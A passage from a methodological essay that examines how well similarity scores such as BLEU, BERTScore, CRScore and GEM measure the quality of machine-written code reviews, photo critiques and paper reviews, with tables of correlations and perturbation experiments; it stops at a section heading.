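A more basic limitation is that the raters only compared each candidate with the reference, which Jiang and colleagues assumed to be accurate, and did not assess the code. The grades, which the paper calls "quality", therefore measure agreement with the reference. If a tool had found a serious bug that the human reviewer missed, its comment would have received a 1. GradedReviews can show that BLEU is poor at recognising a paraphrase, but it can't show that agreeing with the reference makes a comment better. The paper concludes that most of the generated comments are of low quality, but the grades show only that most of them differ from what one reviewer wrote.

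Newer language models appear to match points more reliably. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compared several scores with human annotations of how well code review comments covered defects. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. ROUGE-L reached 0.21 and BLEU-4 reached 0.27, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.67 when judging whether a comment covered a defect. These figures cannot be compared directly with Spearman correlations, which are a different statistic. Coverage is also measured against a list of defects, so even a perfect result would not show that the list was complete.

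### Ratings of the comment itself

Raters have to judge each comment against the code to test whether comments that agree more with a reference are better. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) surveyed 24 studies published between 2015 and 2024. BLEU-4 scores for a system's top suggestion ranged from 1% to 12%, while human inspectors judged 48% to 56% of the generated comments valid.

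The human figures and the BLEU figures come from different systems, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence against BLEU than it looks. RSharer, a tool that looks up old comments on similar code, offered three suggestions for each of 200 pieces of code, and annotators found at least one reasonable comment for 97 of them. An improved version reached 113. This way of counting is also generous, because the share of individual comments that were reasonable could be much lower.

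The survey also describes a manual check of another tool, AUGER. Among 100 comments that did not match the reference, 51% of AUGER's comments were useful, compared with 62% of the human-written ones. AUGER was also one of the four tools in GradedReviews, where raters marked at least 87% of its comments as unrelated to the reference. The samples and criteria differ, but the two results are compatible because a comment can be unrelated to the reference and still help the programmer.

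Naik, Alenius and colleagues (2024) provide a larger test in *CRScore*. Their first example is a code change that checked whether an identifier was all zeros. The human reviewer discussed whether converting the identifier to text would slow the program. A model instead called the check odd and suggested testing for a missing identifier. Naik and colleagues consider both comments valid, but the model's comment got a BLEU score of 0.0458 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be very low for a translation but is unremarkable in this field. Seven of the nine systems in the study had a lower average on the full test set.

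CRScore, a proposed measure for code reviews, compares each review with a machine-generated list of points instead of a human reference critique. A language model writes claims about the code change and its likely effects, and for some programming languages, code analysis tools add possible problems. An embedding model then compares each sentence of the review with each point on the list, and a pair counts as a match if its similarity exceeds about 0.73. Conciseness is the share of sentences that match at least one point, and comprehensiveness is the share of points that match at least one sentence. The overall score, called relevance, is the F1 (harmonic mean) of the two.

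To test it, two raters scored comments by nine systems on about 300 code changes, and also scored the human references. They could consult the code. The table gives Spearman correlations with their ratings of relevance:

| Score | Ranking of the nine systems | Individual comments |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| chrF++ | 0.60 | 0.21 |
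| CRScore | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The widely quoted 0.54 for CRScore is a per-comment correlation, so it is comparable to BLEU's per-comment 0.00, not to BLEU's −0.30, which is a correlation across nine systems. Nine systems are very few for a correlation, and neither BLEU's −0.30 nor BERTScore's 0.35 differs significantly from zero. The correlation for chrF++, which counts shared runs of characters as well as words, is 0.60, but it isn't significant either (p = 0.088). The study gives no evidence that BLEU ranks critics correctly, but it doesn't establish that BLEU ranks them backwards.

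One reason may be that BLEU favored systems whose wording resembled the human comments. On the full test set, CodeReviewer had the highest BLEU score of the nine systems, 0.054, and an LSTM, a small, older type of neural network, came second with 0.047. Both had been trained on human comments from the same dataset, so they had probably picked up their phrasing. But the raters ranked the LSTM second from last. They ranked GPT-3.5 first, although its BLEU score was only 0.037, and Llama-3-8B second, although its score of 0.014 was the lowest.

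The raters also gave the human reference comments low scores. On the five-point scale, these comments averaged 2.13 for relevance, barely above the nine systems' average of 1.99 and well below GPT-3.5's 2.90. A critic that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect similarity score, but these raters would still rate its comments as less relevant than GPT-3.5's.

These results call for some caution because they depend on two raters, a graduate student and an undergraduate, who were both co-authors of the paper. The raters also worked from CRScore's own list of points, after removing wrong or unverifiable ones and adding missing ones. They rated how much of each comment related to the list and how much of the list each comment covered. CRScore estimates the same two quantities from much the same list, so the procedure may favour it over BLEU.

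Naik and colleagues reply that the raters' list was not identical to the metric's, and that GPT-4o correlated better with the ratings even though it saw no list. This is partly convincing, because it shows that the ratings can be predicted without the list. But the raters edited the machine-written list only lightly. About 83% of its claims were correct and stayed, and the raters added between 3 and 9 new ones per 100, depending on the programming language. GPT-4o's prompt also defined a relevant review as one that is both concise and comprehensive, as the raters' instructions did. Its correlation with the ratings shows that this definition can be applied consistently, but not that it identifies good criticism.

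GPT-4o's result of 0.61 may not be evidence for similarity scoring. Naik and colleagues say the model compared each comment with the human reference, but the prompt they print includes only the code change and the comment. If they used that prompt, the result measures how well a language model judges a comment without a reference.

The rating rules can also undervalue a comment that finds a decisive flaw. Under these rules, a comment that covers one point on a long list should get about 2 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, and a low score on one dimension should pull the relevance score down towards it. A comment that identified only a fatal bug would therefore get a low rating, while one that touched on every minor aspect of the change would do well. Some of the listed points are not even faults. One list begins by noting that the change adds a new column to a database table. Like a human reference,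 the list can also be incomplete. The raters settled the additions to it before they rated the comments, so a comment about a bug they had overlooked could look off-topic.

The two datasets suggest that BLEU is weakly related to a comment's agreement with a reference (0.22 in GradedReviews) and almost unrelated to its relevance as CRScore's raters judged it (0.00). The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in code, systems and raters. A cleaner test would have the same people rate the same comments twice, once against the reference and once against the code.

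### Better systems and more references

Most of the systems in these studies were weak by current standards. Summarisation research offers some evidence about how similarity scores compare with human ratings when the outputs are better, and includes a test of whether more references help.

*References Matter* (2025) compared two sets of human ratings. The first, from SummEval, covers news summaries by 16 systems that predate large language models. The second covers summaries that four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote of 48 documents in 12 genres from the GUMSum dataset. In both sets, raters scored each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, not for its agreement with a reference.

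For individual summaries, the scores correlated weakly with human ratings on outputs from older systems, and generally even more weakly on outputs from language models. Adding references steadily improved the correlations for the older systems, but either had no effect on the correlations for language models or slightly weakened them.

Part of the explanation may be that the four models differed little in quality. Their average relevance ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.26 out of 5, and when ratings are this close, chance differences in wording have more influence on the models' order. The human summaries averaged 4.22, which points to a second problem. When a model writes about as well as the people who wrote the references, a larger difference from the reference can be an improvement as easily as a mistake.

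The two sets also differ in genre, raters and number of systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better models. But *References Matter* cites earlier work that found the same decline when outputs improved.

The choice of reference also affected whole rankings. The researchers repeatedly drew one human summary per article at random and used these summaries to rank 20 systems (16 older ones and the four language models). The average Kendall correlation between two such rankings was only 0.38 for BLEU, about 0.62 for ROUGE-L and 0.79 for BERTScore, and some pairs of BLEU rankings were negatively correlated. A team that collected different, equally reasonable references could therefore have reached a different conclusion about which system was best. BERTScore's advantage did not hold for the four language models on GUMSum, where its average fell to 0.17, although a ranking of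 only four systems is very coarse.

These results apply only partly to critiques. Extra reference summaries mostly express the same content in different words, while a second referee may find a flaw that the first one missed. Adding references could therefore help more with critiques than with summaries, even for strong models. For the same reason, rankings based on a single reference are probably less stable for critics than for summarisers.

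### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose evaluators collect 1,000 critiques, of which 20 identify a decisive flaw, and the raters rightly rank those 20 at the top. A similarity score puts the same 20 at the very bottom, because none of the references mentions the flaw, and orders the other 980 exactly as the raters do. Each of the 20 is then 980 places away from its proper rank, and each of the others is 20 places away:

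$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(20 \cdot 980^2 + 980 \cdot 20^2)}{1000\,(1000^2 - 1)} \approx 0.88$$

This is higher than any per-critique correlation in the studies above, for a score that fails on every critique that matters most.

Naik and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own data. In 16 cases the raters gave a comment the top grade and CRScore put it near the bottom, and in 98 cases the reverse happened. The human rater gave the comment "Why do we need these imports?" the highest rating, and CRScore gave it zero. Another comment asked whether the code should use a particular expression that the change had already introduced. The human gave it the lowest rating and CRScore the highest, probably because CRScore tends to overrate comments that quote code. These cases make up about 4% of the comments. Without them, the overall correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.64. Among them, Kendall's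 tau is −0.54. A negative figure is expected because they were selected for their disagreement, but a reader couldn't tell from the overall correlation that such a group exists.

Another weakness of system-level correlations is that averaging the human ratings can hide a critic's failure to find decisive flaws. Suppose 2% of items have a decisive flaw, and finding it raises a critique's rating from 1 to 5. A critic that finds all of these flaws gains only 0.08 points in average rating, so it ranks below a critic that misses them all but scores 0.1 points higher on the other items. A similarity score that reproduced this ranking would have a system-level correlation of 1, even though it ranks the critic that misses every decisive flaw higher.

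To detect such failures, evaluators would need to mark which items have a decisive flaw and which critiques identify it, then report results for those items separately. GradedReviews has no such labels, and CRScore counts every point on its list equally. Labels would help only if the raters could recognise a decisive flaw when a critique pointed it out. CRScore's raters added few points to its lists, which could mean that the lists were nearly complete or that the raters had missed the same things as the model.

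## Experiments that alter a critique or its input

A high correlation with human ratings can hide a score's failure on the few critiques that matter most. A more direct test is to change one thing about a critique, or about what the critic sees, and check whether the score changes. The score should stay the same if someone rewords the critique without changing its content, but it should fall if someone deletes half of the critique's points or makes the critic write it without seeing the item. These tests need no human ratings, because researchers know in advance how the score should respond. But they cover only the changes researchers think to make, and few changes to a text alter exactly one thing.

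### Critiques of photographs

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on critiques of photographs. They collected 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback. Each post has a photograph, a title, critiques by other people and usually a short text by the photographer. The three critiques with the most votes on each post served as references. Nine models each wrote three critiques of every photograph. Eight have open weights and range from 7 to 397 billion parameters, and the ninth is GPT-5.5. In the main prompt, the researchers asked for 50 to 150 words and let the model choose what to discuss.

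The study uses four scores. Three are ROUGE-L, rescaled BERTScore and an embedding similarity that turns each critique into one vector. The fourth, BLEURT, is a model trained to judge whether two translations are equivalent. Each candidate critique gets its best match among the three references. For comparison, the researchers scored each human critique against the other two of the same photograph, which gives a figure for human agreement:

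| Score | Nine models | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.59 to 0.65 | 0.51 |
| BLEURT | −0.93 to −0.60 | −1.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 to 0.147 | 0.147 |
| BERTScore, rescaled | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.11 |

On embedding similarity and BLEURT, all nine models' critiques are closer to the human critiques than the human critiques are to one another, but on ROUGE-L and BERTScore none are. A developer could therefore claim that a model exceeds or falls short of human agreement by choosing which score to report.

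The comparison slightly favours the models, because a model's critique can match any of three references and a human's can match only two. Several of a model's critiques can also match the same reference. Ghiasvand and colleagues corrected for each advantage in turn, and neither correction changed which models were above the human figure on any score.

The second correction did reveal a problem with the best-match rule, which does not penalize a critic for making the same point three times. When each critique had to match a different reference, the BERTScore of the small model Qwen2-VL-7B fell by 59%, while human agreement fell by 39%. The model's three critiques of a photograph were nearly identical, with an average embedding similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.44 for three human critiques.

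### Removing the photograph

For 500 of the posts, the researchers kept the title and text but gave the model either a photograph from another post or no photograph at all. They then compared its critiques with the human critiques of the original photograph. These are the embedding similarities for five of the nine models under the main prompt:

| Model | Right photograph | Wrong photograph | No photograph |
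|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.598 | 0.513 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.624 | 0.516 | 0.600 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.649 | 0.544 | 0.579 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.527 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.541 | 0.579 |

Averaged over all the models and three prompts, a wrong photograph lowers the score by about 0.10, and a missing one lowers it by only about 0.03. The drop without a photograph is probably small largely because the model still has the photographer's post. For example, one photographer mentioned that a butterfly was out of focus and asked about the composition. A model can use that post to write about butterflies, focus and cropping without seeing the picture, and people who have seen the picture will write about the same things.

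Every model scored above the human agreement figure of 0.51 without seeing the photograph. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human figure comes from all 1,227 posts and the models have an extra reference to match. The extra reference adds about 0.04 to a model's score, but subtracting that would still leave eight of the nine models above the human figure under the main prompt. A score "above human agreement" on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a critic has looked at the item.

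Giving the model the wrong photograph lowers the score about three times as much as giving it none, presumably because the model then describes things that aren't in the right one. An experiment with only the wrong photograph would therefore have made the score look more sensitive to the photograph than the no-photograph test suggests. In a related test, *TreeReview* (2025) compared generated reviews of research papers with human reviews of a different paper, which lowered BERTScore by only 1.79 to 2.63 points.

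A small drop could also be due to the critic. If a model makes little use of the photograph, its critique will be about as good without it, and its score should barely change. This may be true of LLaVA-1.6, which scored slightly higher without the photograph. The drop is larger for stronger models, at 0.07 for GPT-5.5 and 0.09 for Kimi-K2.6. Kimi also refused to write a critique without a photograph for 11% of posts, which may have added to its drop. But even GPT-5.5 kept almost 90% of its score. Without the photograph, it can't determine whether the shadows are too dark or the horizon is crooked, so the quality of its critiques must have fallen by more than the score did.

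BERTScore fell by about 0.02 with the wrong photograph and by slightly less with no photograph. These drops are small in absolute terms, but the scores are at most about 0.10.

### Asking for shorter critiques

The human critiques averaged 54 words and the models' critiques 101 to 151. To test the effect of this difference, the researchers changed only the length requested in the main prompt. When the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, Gemma-4-31B's critiques shrank from 122 words to 49. Its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.147 to 0.163 and its BERTScore from 0.103 to 0.164. Six of the seven models tested went from below human agreement to above it on BERTScore. The exception was LLaVA-1.6, which did not follow the length instruction and still produced critiques of 118 words.

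The formula for ROUGE-L, $2m/(c+r)$, shows how this can happen. Here $m$ is the number of matched words, $c$ the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. Working backwards from the average lengths gives a rough value for $m$:

$$m \approx \frac{0.147\,(122+54)}{2} \approx 13, \qquad m \approx \frac{0.163\,(49+54)}{2} \approx 8$$

Gemma's shorter critiques probably shared fewer words with the human critiques, about 8 instead of 13, but scored higher because they contained far fewer unmatched words.

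Shortening the models' critiques raised their similarity scores. But when four language models judged which critique would be more useful to the photographer, the shortened critiques beat human ones less often. Their win rate fell by 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the judge. The shorter critiques may really be better, if the models dropped their weakest points, and the judges may have been wrong, since language-model judges tend to rate longer text higher. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, at least one was affected by something other than usefulness.

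Asking for fewer words also changes what a model writes about. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) avoided this by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measuring the average similarity between different comments. As the length rose from 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.61 with the embedding model BGE, and from 0.90 to 0.97 with DeBERTa. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the model in the photo study, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with no steady trend.

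There is little support for Ghiasvand and colleagues' claim that length partly explains the high embedding similarities. Length hardly affected their embedding model in Liu and Shu's test, and Gemma's embedding similarity fell slightly, from 0.648 to 0.631, when it wrote less. The text of the post is a better explanation. Length could affect BGE scores more, although Liu and Shu shortened both texts in each pair, while an evaluator of critics would normally change only the candidate.

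Word-overlap scores and BERTScore have this problem with summaries as well as photographs. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports that these scores fell consistently in tests as the prose got longer.

### Judging whether two critiques agree

The four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5) also rated how similar a model's critique and a human's were in substance, on a scale where 1 means completely different, 2 mostly different and 3 half similar. Their average ratings ranged from 1.81 to 2.57. Two human annotators rated 150 of the same pairs and gave an average of 2.59. Two critiques can therefore have an embedding similarity of about 0.6 and still make mostly different points.

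The annotators gave the same rating to only 32% of pairs, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43. Each judge's ratings correlated at least as well with the annotators', at 0.53 to 0.58. But neither the judges nor the annotators rated pairs of human critiques. Two people who look at the same photograph often notice different things, so two human critiques might also have been rated mostly different. The ratings therefore can't show that models differ from people more than people differ from one another.

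The judges disagreed much more about usefulness. GPT-4o preferred critiques from the two smallest models tested to human ones in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Gemini and Claude did so in 9% to 12%. All four judges usually preferred critiques from Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 to human ones. GPT-5.5 won 94% of its comparisons, averaged over the judges.

LLM-judged similarity looks better when it is used to rank models. Ranking the six models in this test by average similarity rating gives almost the same order as ranking them by usefulness. The Spearman correlation is 0.94, compared with only 0.43 for ROUGE-L. But six models are very few, and the same judges rated both similarity and usefulness, so the result is too weak to rely on without a larger test that uses independent raters.

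### Counting the aspects a critique mentions

The photo study also uses keyword searches to count how many of seven aspects each critique covers: composition, lighting, colour, exposure, technique, mood and subject. A critique covers an aspect if it matches any of the search patterns the researchers listed for that aspect. The average human critique covers 1.8 aspects, and the average GPT-5.5 critique covers 4.9. Gemma covers 3.6 even in critiques of about human length. Every model mentions composition in more than 97% of its critiques, compared with 48% of human critiques. A score based on these counts would rank every model above the human critics for mentioning topics that apply to almost any photograph.

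To check the patterns, the researchers compared them with GPT-4o's labels for 4,790 critiques. The two methods agreed on 79.6% of 33,530 decisions about whether a critique covered an aspect, while random labels with the same overall rates would agree on about half. The errors are uneven. One person advised the butterfly photographer to pan left so that the butterfly would face the centre. The patterns missed this advice about composition because it contains none of the listed words. GPT-4o found remarks about mood in 49% of human critiques, and the patterns found them in only 13%. GPT-4o also sometimes finds aspects that are absent, and it labelled the same person's "nice monarch" as a remark about colour. The keyword counts therefore probably exaggerate the gap between models and people.

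Keyword hits also can't distinguish a critic that finds a flaw from one that praises it. Someone posted a photograph meant to help sell wood-burned art, and parts of the art were out of focus. One human critic recommended more depth of field, which would make more of the scene sharp. Qwen2-VL-7B praised the shallow depth of field for its "pleasing bokeh effect". Both critiques get a hit for technique. Another human critic noticed the blur but recommended a wider aperture, which would have made it worse. A candidate could match this reference and repeat its mistake.

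The blur in that photograph is close to a decisive flaw, because the picture was supposed to show a product. Most photographs have no comparable flaw. A dark picture may be too dark for one viewer and suitably moody for another, and no single fault refutes it the way a bad lemma refutes a proof. The study shows that similarity scores change little when the item is absent and, in some cases, change a lot with length. It can't show how they change when a critique gains or loses a decisive point.

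Testing that would require items with known decisive flaws. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) creates such items by inserting errors that undermine a paper's reasoning, then compares the reviews a model writes before and after the change. This tests the reviewer rather than a similarity score, but an evaluator could use the same altered papers to test a score.

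### GEM: predicting a human review

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, propose a different kind of similarity score. GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, measures how much a candidate review helps a language model predict a human review of the same paper. The model computes the probability of the human review $y$ with and without the candidate $x$ in its prompt:

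$$\text{GEM}(x, y) = \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) - \log \Pr(\hat{y})$$

The model computes each probability by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the review's successive tokens. The hats mean that GPT-4o has rewritten both reviews as lists of short lines, such as "The reviewer criticizes ...", so that a shared writing style doesn't raise the score. The average over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews, or how much one set reveals about the other.

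This formula gives more credit for matching a rare criticism than a common one. Suppose half of all human reviews complain about weak baselines, and the same complaint in the candidate raises the probability to 80%. The match is worth $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.68 bits. Now suppose 2% of human reviews report that a paper's training and test data overlap, and the same report in the candidate raises the probability to 100%. That match is worth $\log_2(1/0.02)$, or 5.6 bits. Counting matched points would give both matches the same credit, so GEM partly corrects the weighting failure without anyone choosing a weight.

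The rewriting step can undo some of this. The instructions tell GPT-4o to leave out details of the paper's content, including its methods and findings, and those details are often what make a criticism rare. For example, "The same patients appear in both training and test sets" might become "The reviewer criticizes the experimental design", which fits a great many papers.

A variant called GEM-S also gives the model a synopsis $s$ of the paper, usually its abstract:

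$$\text{GEM-S}(x, y \mid s) = \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}, s) - \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid s)$$

A candidate critique that only repeats what the model could infer from the abstract raises the first probability only slightly, so it should score close to zero.

Xu and colleagues first compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The Spearman correlations were 0.48 for GEM-S, 0.43 for GEM, 0.02 for BLEU, −0.06 for BERTScore and −0.24 for ROUGE-L. A GPT-4o examiner, which reads the proposal and grades the review without a reference, had the highest correlation, 0.54.

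### Altering human reviews

They then altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. For each paper, one human review served as the candidate and two others as references. Three of the alterations remove information, so the score should fall:

- Delete every other sentence.
- Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps with sentences that add nothing significant.
- Replace the review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote after reading only the abstract.

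The other three alterations add no information, so the score shouldn't rise. GPT-4o rephrases the review, Llama 3.1 rephrases it, or the researchers pad it with stock sentences and a short summary of its own points. The table gives the change in the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

| Alteration | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o examiner | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
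| Half the sentences deleted | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Gaps filled by GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Review of the abstract alone | −0.69 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4o rephrasing | −0.98 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrasing | −0.92 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Padding | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

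In the third row, replacing a human review with one by a model that had seen only the abstract raised BERTScore by 0.84 standard deviations and hardly changed ROUGE-L. The GPT-4o examiner, which was given the full paper, also scored the abstract-only reviews higher than the human ones.

BLEU scores fell by 0.69 on the abstract-only reviews, but this is weak evidence that BLEU detected the missing content, because they fell even further when GPT-4o rephrased a review. Xu and colleagues say that only GEM and GEM-S avoid significant increases in the last three rows, but their figures show that BLEU avoids them too, since it fell in all three. A test that looks only for increases can't detect BLEU's fault, which is that rephrasing a review lowers the score by almost a full standard deviation even when the content stays the same.

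In the same comparison, plain GEM fell by 0.19 for a review written from the abstract and by 0.11 for a review that Llama had only rephrased. The confidence intervals overlap, so plain GEM does not separate the two cases well. GEM-S separates them much better, with falls of 0.57 and 0.11, because it gives no credit for information already in the abstract.

GEM's robustness also depends on the model that rewrites the reviews. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o as the rewriter, GEM and GEM-S both rose significantly, by 0.11 to 0.16, after Llama 3.1 rephrased a review and after padding. GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell from 0.43 to 0.27. A repeat with GPT-4o as the rewriter and restaurant reviews from Yelp gave the desired results, with GEM falling when the reviews lost information and not changing significantly when a model rephrased them.

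Later work supports the concern about examiners. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 LLM-based measures of review quality on 4,044 rewrites of human reviews that kept their content. The scores of 23 measures changed significantly, although even small changes can be statistically significant in a sample that large. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the GEM tests to seven datasets. LLM judges correlated best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. A new score that estimates mutual information from separate statements was more reliable overall than GEM.

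None of these experiments tests how the score changes when only the statement of a decisive flaw is removed. Deleting every other sentence removes important and trivial points alike, so GEM's average fall of 0.40 standard deviations does not separate their effects. A better test would delete only the sentence that states the decisive flaw from one copy of the critique, delete a common objection of similar length from another, and compare the falls in score.

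### GRE-bench

Xu and colleagues used GEM to build GRE-bench, a benchmark in which 20 models reviewed the 300 ICLR papers. Larger models in a family tended to score higher, which the researchers take as further evidence that GEM works. This support is fairly weak, because larger models are better at many things, and a score that rewarded any one of those things could show the same pattern.

Several large models scored above the average for human reviewers on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract. The researchers then added to the synopsis the strengths and weaknesses that the authors themselves had stated, so that a review could earn credit only for information beyond those. With this change, human reviewers ranked first, and the score of Claude 3 Opus, the best of the models, fell from 25.8 on GEM to 5.9.

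Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat the limitations that authors admit to, while human reviewers often don't bother to. If so, a similarity score can rank a model above human reviewers partly because the model restates what the authors already know. The models in this test are now old, and newer ones might keep their lead, but the synopsis's effect on the ranking is a good reason to use a synopsis.

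### What GEM's guarantee covers

GEM comes with a mathematical guarantee based on an idea of the statistician David Blackwell. Critic H is at least as informative as critic L if someone could produce L's reviews from H's reviews alone, without looking at the papers. For example, L's reviews might be H's reviews with some sentences deleted at random. The guarantee is that, given enough papers, H's average GEM score will be no more than a small amount $\epsilon$ below L's:

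$$\hat{I}(X_H; Y) \geq \hat{I}(X_L; Y) - \epsilon$$

$X_H$ and $X_L$ are the two critics' reviews, $Y$ is the human reviews, and $\hat{I}$ is the average GEM score. The proof assumes that the language model's predictions from H's reviews are close to the true probabilities, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) below $\epsilon$. The argument has three steps:

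$$\hat{I}(X_H; Y) \;\geq\; I(X_H; Y) - C - \epsilon \;\geq\; I(X_L; Y) - C - \epsilon \;\geq\; \hat{I}(X_L; Y) - \epsilon$$

Here $I$ is the true mutual information and $C$ is a constant. $C$ is the same for both critics because it depends only on the human reviews and the model's predictions of them without a candidate. The first step follows from the assumption about the model. The second follows from the data-processing inequality, since processing H's reviews without new information can't increase their mutual information with the human ones. The third holds because no forecast has a better expected logarithmic score than the true probabilities.

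The guarantee covers only pairs of critics in which one could supply everything the other does. Suppose one critic reports only whether a paper's baselines are weak, and another reports only whether the paper has a certain decisive flaw. Nobody could work out either critic's reviews from the other's without reading the papers, so the guarantee doesn't determine which should score higher.

The actual order then depends on how common each fault is and how often referees mention it. If half of all papers have weak baselines and referees judge this correctly 80% of the time, a critic that always judges it correctly shares 0.28 bits per paper with them. If the decisive flaw occurs in 2% of papers, a critic that always finds it shares only 0.14 bits per paper with the referees, even if they never miss it. Each match on the flaw is worth 5.6 bits, but matches are too rare to make up the difference.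 If the referees catch only one such flaw in ten, the figure drops to 0.011 bits, and the critic that checks baselines shares about 24 times as much.

Even where the guarantee applies, it allows ties. A third critic that reports both faults is more informative than the one that reports only weak baselines, so its score should be at least as high. But if no referee ever mentions the decisive flaw, the two critics share the same amount of information with the referees, and the third gains nothing on GEM even if it finds the flaw in every paper that has it.

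## Which objections get matched in peer review

The comparison of the two critics above used invented rates for how often papers have weak baselines and how often referees notice them. Real rates are available for peer review because some conferences and journals publish their reviews, which researchers can compare point by point with a model's review of the same paper. These comparisons show which kinds of points models and referees both raise, but few record which point decided whether the paper was accepted.

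### GPT-4 and human reviewers

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024) was the first large comparison of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 write feedback on 3,096 accepted papers from 15 *Nature* family journals and on 1,709 ICLR submissions. GPT-4 then extracted the criticisms from this feedback and from the human reviews, paired the ones that matched, and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. It tended to match too leniently, so the researchers kept only pairs rated 7 ("strongly related") or higher.

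The researchers' main measure is the hit rate (precision), the share of GPT-4's criticisms that a given referee also made. To measure human agreement, they replaced GPT-4's list with another referee's, cut to the same number of criticisms.

| Comparison | *Nature* journals (%) | ICLR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one referee | 30.85 | 39.23 |
| Two referees | 28.58 | 35.25 |
| GPT-4 and at least one referee | 57.55 | 77.18 |
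| GPT-4 and a referee of a different paper | 0.43 | 3.91 |

GPT-4 agreed with a referee about as often as a second referee did. But this comparison uses the hit rate, which measures precision, so it doesn't fall when GPT-4 misses a point the referee raised, even a fatal error. Liang and colleagues got similar results with three other measures, including the Jaccard index, which does count missed points. All four measures give a fatal error the same weight as any other criticism.

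The last row of the table is a control, in which the researchers compared GPT-4's feedback on each paper with reviews of a different paper. For the *Nature* papers, the other paper came from the same journal and subject category, and for ICLR it came from the same year. If the original matches had come mostly from remarks that fit any paper, most of them would have remained after this change, but almost none did. This is good evidence that GPT-4's feedback was not purely generic.

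The control is weaker evidence that the matched points were more than common objections adapted to the paper. Suppose a referee asks for a translation system to be tested on more languages, and GPT-4's request matches because it asks for the same thing. After the swap, GPT-4's request is compared with a referee's request to test an image classifier on more photographs. Both are the common objection "test on more data", but a judge looking for a strong relation would probably reject the pair because the details differ. A common objection can therefore match on the right paper but not after the swap. The control also doesn't test whether the matched points were the most important ones.

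### Points that several referees raise

Liang and colleagues offer two other results as evidence that GPT-4 tends to find the major problems. GPT-4 was more likely to make a point if several referees had made it:

| Referees who raised the point | *Nature* journals: GPT-4 also raised it (%) | ICLR: GPT-4 also raised it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11.39 | 15.39 |
| Two | 20.67 | 26.21 |
| Three or more | 31.67 | 39.33 |

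It also matched more of the comments near the top of a review, where referees may put their most serious concerns. For the *Nature* journals, it matched 21.23% of the comments in the first quarter of a review and 16.74% of those in the second quarter.

Three referees may all raise a point because it is serious or because it is easy to see. A missing baseline, for example, is easier to notice than a false step in a proof. If anyone finds the decisive flaw in a hard item, that flaw will usually belong in the first row of the table, where GPT-4 was least likely to raise the same point.

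Matching errors may also explain a little of the trend. Three annotators each checked the matches in a sample of 12,035 pairs of comments, and about 22% of the pairs GPT-4 had matched were wrong. When three referees raise the same point, there are three versions of it to match, so GPT-4 can make this mistake three times. If mistakes are equally likely for every version, they account for about 5 of the 20 percentage points between the first and last rows for the *Nature* journals.

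Liang and colleagues found that matches were most common on rejected papers. GPT-4's hit rate with a referee was 47.09% for rejected ICLR papers and 30.63% for the best accepted ones, while the hit rate between two referees was 43.80% and 23.54%. (The paper's abstract gives 43.80% as GPT-4's figure.) They suggest that rejected papers have more obvious faults, which both people and models find. If so, a high average score on a mixed set of papers may come mostly from those with obvious faults.

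The researchers also labelled the comments on 500 ICLR papers by subject. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often as the referees did, while the referees asked 6.71 times as often for ablations, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. Almost any paper could use another dataset, but a useful request for an ablation usually depends on knowing which part of the method is supposed to produce the results. Some of the 308 researchers who tried the system on their own papers similarly complained that it gave little in-depth criticism of method design.

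### Where models and experts look

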